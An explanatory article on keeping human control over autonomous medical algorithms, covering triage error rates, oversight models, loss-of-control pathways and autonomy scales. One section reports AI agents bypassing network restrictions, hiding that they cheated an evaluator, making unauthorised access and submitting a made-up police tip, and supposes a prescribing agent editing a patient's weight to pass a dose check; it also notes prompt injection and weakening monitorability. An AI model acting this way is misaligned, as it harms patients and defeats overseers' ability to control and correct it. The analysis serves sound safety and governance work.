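# Human control over medical algorithms that decide on their own

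## Medical algorithms that act without a clinician

An autonomous medical algorithm is software whose decisions about a patient's care take effect without a clinician approving each one. It may send a patient home, book an appointment for next week instead of today, set a dose or issue a prescription. Most medical software instead shows a doctor or nurse a score or warning, and they decide what to do.

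The boundary is less clear in practice. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, a paper on health systems in sub-Saharan Africa, count a system as autonomous when it analyses a particular patient's data without a clinician's input at the time, produces a result for someone to act on, and has no mandatory human review between the result and the action. Software that a hospital buys to aid its radiologists may meet this definition if review is not mandatory and, on busy nights, staff act on the software's reading before any radiologist has looked. In other cases the autonomy is deliberate. Brown and Yamoah describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where programs that read chest X-rays can run at sites with no trained reader because radiologists are scarce. A patient may be sent for further tests, or home, on the program's reading alone. Brown and Yamoah relied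 on published guides and studies, not on observation of clinics, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### One patient's way through triage

Triage means sorting patients by urgency or need to decide whom to see, where and how soon. Emergency departments do it when patients arrive, ambulance services do it by telephone, and general practitioners (GPs, Britain's family doctors) increasingly do it through online forms.

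A hypothetical 61-year-old woman wakes with an ache across her upper back and some breathlessness, and fills in her GP practice's form. Software can advise by showing a nurse her answers with a note that the heart is a possible cause, and the nurse decides whether to follow it. It can prepare an action, such as a booking for that afternoon that the nurse must confirm. Or it can act by offering her a slot a week from Thursday, which she accepts without any clinician having read the form.

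If she goes to an emergency department instead, the same possibilities apply. The software may show a score beside the triage nurse's judgement, fill in an urgency category for the nurse to sign, or place her in the queue directly. After her blood test and heart tracing, it may suggest that she is fit to leave, draft the discharge letter, or discharge her. Preparing an action is closer to acting than it looks, because confirming a ready-made booking takes far less thought than making one.

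### Counting the errors

Under-triage is rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage is rating them as more urgent. If a woman is having a heart attack, making her wait until a week from Thursday is under-triage, and it could kill her. If she has strained a muscle, sending an ambulance is over-triage, and it delays help for whoever needed that ambulance.

Suppose that an algorithm sorts 1,000 invented patients who contact a GP practice, 50 of whom need care the same day.

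| | Algorithm: urgent | Algorithm: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 45 | 5 (under-triage) | 50 |
| Truly not urgent | 95 (over-triage) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients whom the algorithm rates as urgent (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it rates as non-urgent (855 of 950, also 90%). Negative predictive value is the share of its "not urgent" ratings that are right (855 of 860, or 99.4%).

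The negative predictive value matters most to a patient whom the software turns away, but it is also the easiest of these figures to overrate. Software that rated all 1,000 patients as non-urgent would score 95% on it while missing every emergency. The value also depends on the share of patients who are urgent. In an emergency department where 300 of every 1,000 patients are urgent, the same algorithm, with sensitivity and specificity still at 90%, would miss 30 people instead of 5, and its negative predictive value would drop to 95.5%. A single accuracy figure from a developer is therefore of little use to readers who don't know which patients it came from.

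### Rules, classifiers and agents

The oldest kind of medical algorithm follows fixed rules that people wrote, such as giving a same-day appointment to any patient over 40 with chest pain. Anyone can read the rules, and the same answers from a patient always produce the same result. The rules fail on patients their writers did not foresee, such as a woman whose heart attack feels like backache.

Developers train a classifier on examples. For example, they might give it thousands of skin photographs, each with the eventual diagnosis, and it learns which patterns go with which label. Its output is usually a probability, and people choose the threshold at which a probability becomes a decision. Lowering the threshold for "urgent" reduces under-triage but increases over-triage. Even the developers often can't tell why the classifier produced a particular result, but its task is limited to one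 type of input and a short list of outputs, and a tester can measure its error rate on a sample of cases.

Language-model agents have much less clearly defined limits. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own, and an agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal. A medical agent might question a patient, look through the record, choose a drug and send the prescription. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the class of AI that includes language models. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is concerned that these devices accept open-ended inputs, perform several sub-tasks, give varying outputs to similar inputs, and change whenever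 somebody alters the underlying model or its instructions. Nobody can test every conversation in advance. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

Some designs combine a language model with a rules system. ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, is paying Updoc to build an agent like this for heart-failure patients. The language model holds the conversation, and a rules system built by clinicians checks each action the model proposes against approved protocols before it is carried out. These checks limit what the agent can do but protect less against its misunderstandings. If the model records the wrong answer about breathlessness, a rule may approve the wrong dose.

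### Where the people stand

European Commission guidelines from 2019 popularized three terms for human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With humans in command, people decide whether, where and within what limits the system runs, without reviewing each case.

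*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates the terms with examples from clinical trials. Software that selects candidates for a trial has a human in the loop if a researcher confirms each selection. Software that processes reports of non-serious side effects has a human on the loop if it handles most of them alone and passes the doubtful ones to a person (escalation). Usage is not settled, though. In the paper's example of humans in command, a researcher approves or rejects the software's predictions, which is a human in the loop by the definitions above. A clearer example would be a hospital board that lets software discharge only adults with one type of skin lesion, and only at two named clinics.

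Only a human in the loop can catch a wrong decision before it reaches the patient. An autonomous algorithm by definition has no such person, so its safety depends on the people who monitor it and those who set its limits. Kandikatla and Radeljić would keep a human in the loop wherever the risk is medium or high, though they concede that an emergency may not allow time for review. Under that scheme, an automated external defibrillator should need a doctor's approval before it shocks a patient's heart, but these devices have operated without one for decades.

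### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

Automated external defibrillators are kept in public places such as airports and schools for bystanders to use when someone collapses. The bystander sticks two pads on the person's chest, and an algorithm reads the heart's electrical rhythm and determines whether a shock would help. The FDA's guidance page *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* distinguishes semi-automated models, which prompt the user to press a button, from fully automated ones, which deliver the shock without user intervention. The button formally puts a human in the loop, but a bystander cannot read a heart tracing and has no grounds for overruling the machine, so the algorithm makes the medical decision in both models.

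The American Heart Association set accuracy goals for that decision. *Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms* reports that the algorithm should have a sensitivity above 90% for rhythms that need a shock, and a specificity above 95% for rhythms that do not, rising to 99% for a normal heartbeat. The goals allow a higher rate of missed shocks than of needless ones, which makes sense because the device reads the rhythm again within about two minutes and has another chance to detect one it missed.

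Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, tested an automated external defibrillator (AED) on 285 people whom the Paris Fire Brigade treated for cardiac arrest. Three emergency physicians reviewed the recordings afterwards. The device advised a shock in 657 of the 692 analyses where the heart was in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that a shock can stop (a sensitivity of 94.9%). It wrongly advised a shock in 10 of the 1,720 analyses of other rhythms. The sensitivity may be slightly overstated because the study included only patients for whom the device had advised a shock at its first analysis. Some of the authors also work for the manufacturer.

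The same study reports a failure that the designers had planned for. Chest compressions distort the signal, and the algorithm misclassified a flat line as a shockable rhythm in 72 of 535 analyses made during compressions. The device does not shock on that reading, but prompts a pause in compressions and takes a clean five-second reading, which corrected all 72 errors.

The FDA approved the first closed-loop insulin pump in 2016. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates the insulin needed, and the pump delivers it. In most systems the wearer still enters meals by hand. A reading every five minutes makes 288 a day, far too many for a clinician to approve, but each adjustment is small and the next reading shows its effect. The wearer is "on the loop", which means supervising the pump without approving each adjustment. If the sensor signal drops out,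 the pump typically sounds an alarm and returns to a preset rate.

Doctors and regulators could accept these machines because each does one narrow job using one kind of measurement, and because waiting for a clinician would defeat the purpose. A defibrillator has to act within seconds, and a pump has to act throughout the day. Engineers could also list the ways the machines can fail and test for them. Even so, the hardware often failed. Healio (2015) reported that defibrillators had been recalled 111 times since 2005, affecting more than 2 million devices, and had been the subject of about 72,000 failure reports. Many involved design faults or poor control of components. The FDA responded by requiring premarket approval, a more rigorous review than the devices had faced before.

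Triage fits these conditions poorly. Patients can have any complaint, a clinician could usually look at the case within minutes or hours, and when a patient is wrongly sent home, there is no new reading two minutes later that could reveal the mistake.

### The systems in use and the American push for more

Autonomous software has moved into triage and prescribing. In England, a system called DERM assesses images of skin lesions and discharges some of the patients whose lesions it rates as benign. Smart Triage, also in England, sorts requests for GP appointments. In the US state of Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that doctors wrote. Nolla Health's app began writing new prescriptions there on October 5, 2026, for eight topical acne medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

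Utah had to set aside its own law for the Nolla pilot, because normally only licensed clinicians may prescribe. As of mid-2026, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. The pilot is a narrow, temporary exception.

Federal health officials want to go further. Their main argument is the shortage of doctors, since nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. In September 2026 ARPA-H awarded contracts under ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme to develop agents that look after people with heart failure between visits. The agents are meant to adjust appointments, medication, diet and exercise without a cardiologist's oversight, and their makers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months, according to TechTarget's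 *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*. Stanford University is building a second AI system to do part of the monitoring. ARPA-H expects such agents to eventually coordinate triage, prescribe new drugs and make diagnoses, its programme manager said in TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*.

Jewett reported in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* that some government officials think medical AI is being deployed too fast and on too little evidence. The Spokesman-Review cites an Oxford experiment in which 1,200 volunteers played patients in conversations with chatbots from OpenAI and Meta, and the right condition was identified only 34% of the time. Today's models are much better, but part of the problem was that people describe their symptoms differently to a chatbot than to a doctor. A stronger model will fix that only if it asks better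 questions.

The rules are not yet settled. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reported that a Senate committee chairman has circulated a draft bill that would divide AI health products between two federal agencies according to risk. The FDA says in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In the paper, the agency proposes grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, and asks how to weigh under- and over-escalation in triage. MedTech Dive reported that the agency also raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards. With defibrillators, the agency did the opposite and tightened its review before sale after failure reports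 accumulated.

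## How people could lose control of a medical algorithm

Monitoring a device after it goes on sale protects patients only if somebody can still act on the findings. People lose control of an algorithm when they can no longer notice, correct or stop what it does, even if they have the formal authority to do so. For example, a hospital board with full authority to switch off its triage software has still lost control of it if the hospital no longer employs nurses who could triage patients themselves.

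Researchers who study advanced AI usually mean something more drastic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that only classifies skin lesions is not general-purpose, so it could never meet that definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), under which humans lose control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That would cover the hospital board. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. In medicine, this could happen in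 five main ways, and in four of them the software follows its instructions.

### Starting with a hazard analysis

Before a hospital or practice gives software any autonomy, it should work out how its control over that software could fail. Safety engineers do this with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI. The method attributes accidents to failures of control as well as to broken parts. A team lists the harms it wants to prevent, then diagrams who can act on the system and what information each person gets back. For each action, the team asks what would happen if nobody took it, or if someone took it wrongly, too early, too late, or for too short or too long a time. The team then looks for the causes of each failure.

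Take the 61-year-old woman with the aching back, whose GP practice lets software book appointments. The harm to prevent is a heart attack while she waits for her slot a week from Thursday. Part of the analysis might look like this:

| Who | What they can do | What they need to see | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty GP | Move her to today | Her answers, within hours | The GP sees only forms rated urgent |
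| Practice manager | Switch the software off | Missed emergencies, week by week | Nobody is free to sort forms by hand |
| Clinical safety officer | Exclude some complaints from the software's remit | Errors by complaint and patient group | Each practice has too few cases to show a pattern |
| Developer | Correct the algorithm | What happened to patients rated non-urgent | Hospital diagnoses never reach the developer |

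In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three groups of overseers: those who correct single outputs in real time, those who watch overall results and redesign the system, and those who enforce rules and contracts. Gaube and colleagues also stress that oversight doesn't happen unless an organisation assigns it to someone. In their example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the software's performance over time. Any role in a team's own table that has no named person beside it is a hazard.

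### Review becomes a formality

Human review can continue as a formality long after it has stopped changing any decisions. A nurse who has agreed with the software 200 times in a row has little reason to read the next form closely. Experiments on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong) suggest that many people in that position won't read it closely.

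Language models may make this worse. In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a doctor who receives a fluent, finished account of a case, with a diagnosis and plan, will check that account instead of forming their own. The doctor could still overrule the software but would consider fewer alternatives. They also cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone did better than both the doctors who had access to it and those who did not.

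A practice also cannot count on better software to solve the problem. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. So if a practice buys a more accurate algorithm, its reviewers may add less than before, or even do harm.

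Wilson and colleagues use their paper's title as a name for advertising a "human in the loop" without evidence that the human has any effect. They point to a legal incentive for this practice, since some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and adding a nominal reviewer can keep those rights from applying. The reviewer is then responsible but lacks the means to prevent harm, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

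An early sign that people are losing control is that reviewers change far fewer decisions than the algorithm gets wrong. The hypothetical algorithm that sorted 1,000 patients made 100 errors. If the nurses who sign off its ratings change only four ratings, their catch rate (the share of the algorithm's errors they correct) is at most 4%. A practice can calculate this before any patient is harmed if it has measured the algorithm's error rate separately.

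### The permitted scope widens

Suppose a GP practice lets software book appointments for adults under 50 with coughs and colds. It works well, and when winter comes the practice raises the age limit to 70. Then it adds back pain because those request forms are piling up. A nurse must confirm bookings for the new groups, but the nurses fall behind, so the practice manager sets the software to confirm any booking that has waited 30 minutes. Each change is small and has a sensible reason, but the software can now decide alone about a 61-year-old woman, and nobody has tested it on patients like her.

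Sometimes people lose control of a medical algorithm without anyone deciding to give it up. Xu and colleagues describe general-purpose tools that are not certified as medical devices but come to guide care as staff gradually change how they work. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* that health organisations already use agents such as Dragon Copilot to turn consultations into notes, referral letters and updates to the patient's record. A referral letter usually includes how urgent the case is, so if a busy doctor signs the draft without reading it, software that the hospital bought for paperwork ends up triaging the patient.

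Competition also encourages people to give up control of medical algorithms. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies which keep strict human oversight will lose out to companies that hand more over to AI. A clinic that checks the algorithm's decision in every case will have longer queues than one that doesn't, and patients and funders notice queues sooner than missed diagnoses.

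Widening an algorithm's scope isn't wrong in itself, but drift widens it without a public decision that somebody could object to, such as Utah's waiver for the acne app. The practice can catch drift by comparing the patients and permissions covered by its original tests with those in last month's log. Any difference that no later test covers is a warning, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

### The staff and skills needed to take over disappear

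A hypothetical group of practices receives 600 online forms a day. A nurse needs about four minutes to sort one, so sorting them all by hand takes 40 hours, or five nurses on eight-hour shifts. The group introduces triage software and, over two years, doesn't replace the nurses who leave, until only one remains. If the software starts making dangerous errors, the manager can switch it off, but the remaining nurse can sort only 120 forms a day, and the other 480 will go unread. Keeping the faulty software running may then be the safer choice, in which case the group has lost control of it even though the off switch works.

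Staff can stay in their jobs but lose the skills to work without the algorithm. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which clinicians' unaided detection of tumours fell by about 6% within three months of the introduction of AI support. Xu and colleagues distinguish this loss, called deskilling, from "never-skilling", in which trainees who have always had the software never learn to do the work. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for both comes from conceptual arguments, one-off observations and simulations rather than studies that followed clinicians over years.

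Human skill may decline before the software is good enough to rely on. When people expect a task to be automated, they stop investing in the human ability to do it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A hospital that expects to automate triage in five years has little reason to train triage nurses now, and a young nurse has little reason to specialise in it. If the software then performs poorly, the hospital may have to use it anyway because it has too few trained nurses.

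Budget decisions give earlier warning of lost control than error rates do. The warning signs include vacant triage posts, cancelled training and a savings plan that assumes the software will stay. It also helps to track when staff last ran the service by hand for a full day. Gaube and colleagues count taking over from a failing system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, and even that requires someone who understands what is happening at the time.

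### One system's blind spot repeats across a whole population

Different clinicians make different mistakes, but an algorithm that serves a whole country makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose that 1,000,000 patients go through triage and 500 of them have a rare presentation, such as a heart attack that feels like backache. Clinicians miss 20% of these cases, or 100 patients. The algorithm misses all 500, even though it is more accurate overall.

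| | Clinicians | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Errors among 1,000,000 patients | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Patients with the rare presentation | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, missed | 100 | 500 |

The algorithm makes 20,000 fewer errors in total but misses 400 more heart attacks. An ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the additional missed heart attacks. A test on 1,000 patients has about a 61% chance of including nobody with the rare presentation. A test on 10,000 would include about five such patients, and missing all five would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

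A second assessment also helps less when the same algorithm makes it. If the 100 patients whom clinicians missed see another clinician, who also misses 20%, only 20 of the original 500 are missed twice. The same algorithm, given the same answers, would turn away all 500 again. The figure of 20 is based on the assumption that clinicians' errors are independent. Clinicians learn from the same textbooks and share some blind spots, so the real number would be higher, but still well below 500.

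A second AI used as a check may not catch the first one's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that agents built on the same base model may fail in the same way, although it found little evidence of this so far from systems in use. The ADVOCATE programme plans to have one AI system help monitor the heart-failure agents, but this check would be weaker if both relied on the same base model.

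One advantage of identical errors is that a single update can fix them for everyone once the developer knows about the blind spot, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor in a country overnight. But somebody has to notice the blind spot first. If 500 missed patients are spread over 100 practices, each practice has about five, perhaps over a year, and the hospital that treats each heart attack may never learn that software had rated the patient as non-urgent. The UN panel names medicine among the fields that learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, but clinicians file a report only after they suspect an incident, and five scattered cases may look like bad luck. The pattern would show up only in pooled records, where the same diagnosis would recur among patients whom the software had told to wait.

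### An agent acts beyond its instructions

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had done things nobody asked for. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN panel's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

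The AI company Anthropic described four incidents of unauthorised access by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A second search, through about 481 million, found no others as serious.

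Anthropic's later report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers milder behaviour with minimal real-world impact, but the cases are closer to clinical work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Another, working through example tasks on web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28.

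None of these incidents involved a clinical system, and much about them does not apply to one. The most serious happened in cybersecurity exercises, which require hacking skills, and Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards its released models have. An agent that can only book, reschedule or escalate to a nurse, with no access to the open internet, has far fewer ways to do damage. We also cannot estimate from these incidents how often a clinical agent would overstep.

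The tendency to keep going after being blocked carries over to medical agents. Suppose a prescribing agent proposes a dose and a rules system rejects it as too high for the patient's weight. An agent that treats the rejection as an obstacle might change the recorded weight and try again. Hospitals also keep practice copies of their record systems for training, and an agent could mistake the live system for a copy. A ten-week delay in detection would matter too, because a patient could be taking the wrong drug the whole time. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes attacks in which outsiders take over an agent by hiding instructions in a website or database that it reads, and clinical agents read many documents written by other people.

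Developers often use a second AI to monitor an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are declining in the newest models. For instance, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind those findings, that some of the decline was faster than they had anticipated. AISI tested general models, not medical products, but a company that builds a clinical agent on one of these models faces the same problem.

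AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. A hospital can't lower the stakes of prescribing, but it can decide what the agent can access. It should also treat any attempt by the agent to get around a refusal as a warning, even if the attempt failed or did no harm.

### How severe the risk is

One view is that talk of losing control to AI is misplaced in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report* lists abilities relevant to loss of control, including making plans, deceiving overseers and copying itself to another computer. A triage classifier, which only sorts patients into categories, can do none of these. On this view the danger is that institutions come to depend on the classifier, and the remedy is good management, which means keeping the nurses, testing the software and pooling the records. The report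 distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily, and a classifier can cause only the passive kind.

The opposing view is that medicine is moving from classifiers to agents, and that agents built on general models inherit those models' risks. The *International AI Safety Report* names three conditions for active loss of control: the AI has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. In February 2026 it judged that current systems posed no immediate risk, partly because agents couldn't work on their own for long. But in September Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in the OpenAI incident. The panel gave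 no probability for a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident was no assurance that people would keep control of more capable agents.

These views are mostly about different kinds of software, and each is right about the kind it describes. Dependence is the only problem with a skin-lesion classifier. An agent that can prescribe is much easier to control if the hospital keeps its permissions narrow, which will get harder as the agent becomes more useful. Dependence also makes an agent's misbehaviour more dangerous, because a hospital without spare staff can't easily switch the agent off.

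Kulveit and colleagues take the argument about dependence much further. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. If AI does the work, that reason disappears, and voting or consumer choice may be too weak to replace it. The same reasoning applies to a hospital, which has to listen to its nurses because it can't run without them. Nurses can refuse an unsafe order, report it or go on strike, while triage software does none of this. Patients could still complain or switch hospitals, but switching achieves little if every hospital uses the same software. Kulveit and colleagues think such changes across society could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction. Dependence in medicine alone would be far less harmful, though it could still lead to many deaths.

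Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios like this one include the feedback that speeds the process up but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, as people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. This objection is stronger in medicine than in most fields, because the medical professions are well organised and the law restricts who may practise. Some members of the public also appear to have noticed the problem. Nayan and colleagues classified 6,514 posts about security, privacy and trust in healthcare AI from 14 medical communities on Reddit, and human oversight was the most common concern, at 31.6%, although Reddit users are not a representative sample.

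Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem may not be enough, because institutions that hold back on using AI lose ground to those that don't, which then gain influence over the rules. In medicine, the outcome probably depends on how visible the harm is. Nurses can organise against job cuts they see coming, but 500 missed heart attacks across 100 practices will draw no such response if nobody has counted them.

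## Deciding how much an algorithm may do alone

A hospital that wants to keep an algorithm's permissions narrow must describe them exactly. The terms "autonomous" and "assistive" are too vague, because the same software might warn a nurse on one ward and order a blood test by itself on another. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples in this table are hypothetical and set in a GP practice.

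| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Displays a patient's answers beside her medical record |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a decision | Suggests a same-day appointment |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorise | Fills in a booking for the nurse to confirm |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without anyone authorising the case | Books the appointment itself for complaints on an approved list |
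| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts it | Books, follows up, orders tests and revises the plan over several weeks |

### Rating a task and an action

Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of a task with an action, in the workflow where staff use it, rather than to a whole product. Sorting requests is a task, while offering a slot today and offering one next week are different actions. A practice could let its software book same-day appointments alone (A3), since being seen early rarely hurts anyone, but require a nurse to confirm any longer wait (A2).

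The level depends mainly on whether the software is allowed to carry out the action and whether a person authorises each case. Both can change while the software stays the same. When the practice manager in the earlier example set bookings to be confirmed automatically after 30 minutes, the tool went from A2 to A3. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical agents, recommends granting autonomy separately for each combination of task, care pathway version and hospital unit, so permission for one ward would not carry over to another.

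Scales that rate whole systems do not show how easily mistakes in each task can be detected. *BehaviorSFT* (2025) uses levels 0 to 5, much like the scale for self-driving cars. Its examples of level 4 include both adjusting a drug dose within set limits and triaging patients by urgency. A wrong dose may show up in the next blood test, but a wrong triage decision may never be detected.

The step from A2 to A3 matters most because it removes the human in the loop, the last person who could stop a wrong decision before it takes effect. The step from A1 to A2 matters less because a careful doctor can still refuse a ready-made order. The step from A3 to A4 expands the authority to act alone that the algorithm already has.

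Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. If nurses confirm bookings without reading them, the practice is effectively running at A3 and needs the A3 safeguards.

### Writing the permission down

A scope of practice sets out what a nurse or pharmacist may do. Liu and Liu adapt the idea into an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the software may do and under what conditions. For the booking tool, it might cover adults under 50 with coughs and colds, on weekdays when a duty GP is present, and exclude anyone who mentions chest pain or breathlessness.

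They pair it with an autonomy safety case, which links the permission to evidence from the place where the software will run and lists the remaining risks. A practice might claim that its tool rarely misses an urgent cough, support the claim with a test on its own past requests, and acknowledge that some patients describe breathlessness as tiredness. If a condition that the permission depends on fails, for instance because the duty GP is ill, the practice should reduce or suspend the permission.

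Written limits are often missing. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) examined 557 "skills", packages that equip an AI agent for particular healthcare tasks. Only 163 (29%) included an explicit disclaimer or statement of scope.

### Autonomy as something to earn

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels of autonomy that a system must earn in order. It begins by monitoring and raising alerts. Once it has proved reliable, it may make recommendations and help prepare messages, but people review all its outputs. If there is then convincing evidence that it behaves safely and stably, it may take a limited direct part in clearly defined tasks, under continued supervision.

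The top level corresponds roughly to A3, and nothing in the scheme corresponds to A4. The middle level combines recommending an action with preparing one, which Liu and Liu separate. Liu and Liu's scale is therefore better for describing what a system may do now, while Zabolotnii and colleagues say more about how it should get permission to do more. Zabolotnii and colleagues do not attach an error rate to each level, so a hospital would still have to decide what counts as convincing.

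The American Medical Association took a similar position in a non-binding framework in October 2026. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* reports that, under the framework, AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Liu and Liu say that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some systems.

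### Four systems on the scale

Software may use the same prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at three levels. If it warns a nurse that a patient may have sepsis, it is at A1. If it also fills in orders for antibiotics and blood tests for a doctor to sign, it is at A2. If it sends the blood-test order itself, that action is at A3.

UpDoc, made by the company that ARPA-H is funding to build a heart-failure agent, gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2025), a clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms, and the software calculates the next dose. By default, no change can exceed 20%. The software can raise the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin,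 and can lower it daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and directs the patient to seek medical attention.

The clinician has authorised the plan but not each dose, so UpDoc is at A3. Its limits have to work together, because if a patient's readings stayed high, five increases of 20% could raise a dose from 20 units to about 50 in less than two weeks, and only the maximum dose would prevent further increases.

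The FDA cleared UpDoc without clinical testing, relying on software, cybersecurity and usability tests and the product's similarity to an older dose calculator. Shrestha (2026), in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, traces the product to a Stanford randomised trial of a voice assistant for managing insulin. The company says it uses language models to talk to patients, but the FDA's public documents identify no such model, and Shrestha could not confirm that the company was describing the version the agency cleared. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later updates to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

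A GP triage tool that books appointments directly is also at A3, but it is harder to supervise than UpDoc because there is no routine follow-up reading that could reveal a mistake.

An agent that changes treatment over weeks is at A4 if it can revise its plan as it goes. UpDoc also acts over weeks, but it applies a fixed method that a clinician chose. A companion paper, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026), describes how an agent could cause harm through a series of reasonable actions. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug against blood clots that requires regular blood tests, is travelling when a test is due. The agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Closing the task deletes the only reminder, and no one is responsible for ensuring the test happens.

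Each of those actions could be undone, but the patient may bleed before anyone realises that something needs undoing. Liu and Liu therefore distinguish reversibility, whether a single action can be undone, from recoverability, whether people can still redirect the patient's care in time. They propose a ledger of unfinished obligations, each with a deadline and a responsible person. The agent cannot close these obligations on its own. If too little time remains to arrange and review the test, the agent automatically loses permission to postpone it again or change the dose. The proposal is untested, but Liu and Liu cite a benchmark in which agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks while scoring only 32% to 88% on triage quality, so completing a task is poor evidence that the care was safe.

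### Criteria for delegating

To judge how dangerous a permission is, a hospital should consider not only the algorithm's level of autonomy but also whether staff can reverse the decision, how much time they have to review it, whether they would notice an error, how severe the harm could be, and whether a clinician is available.

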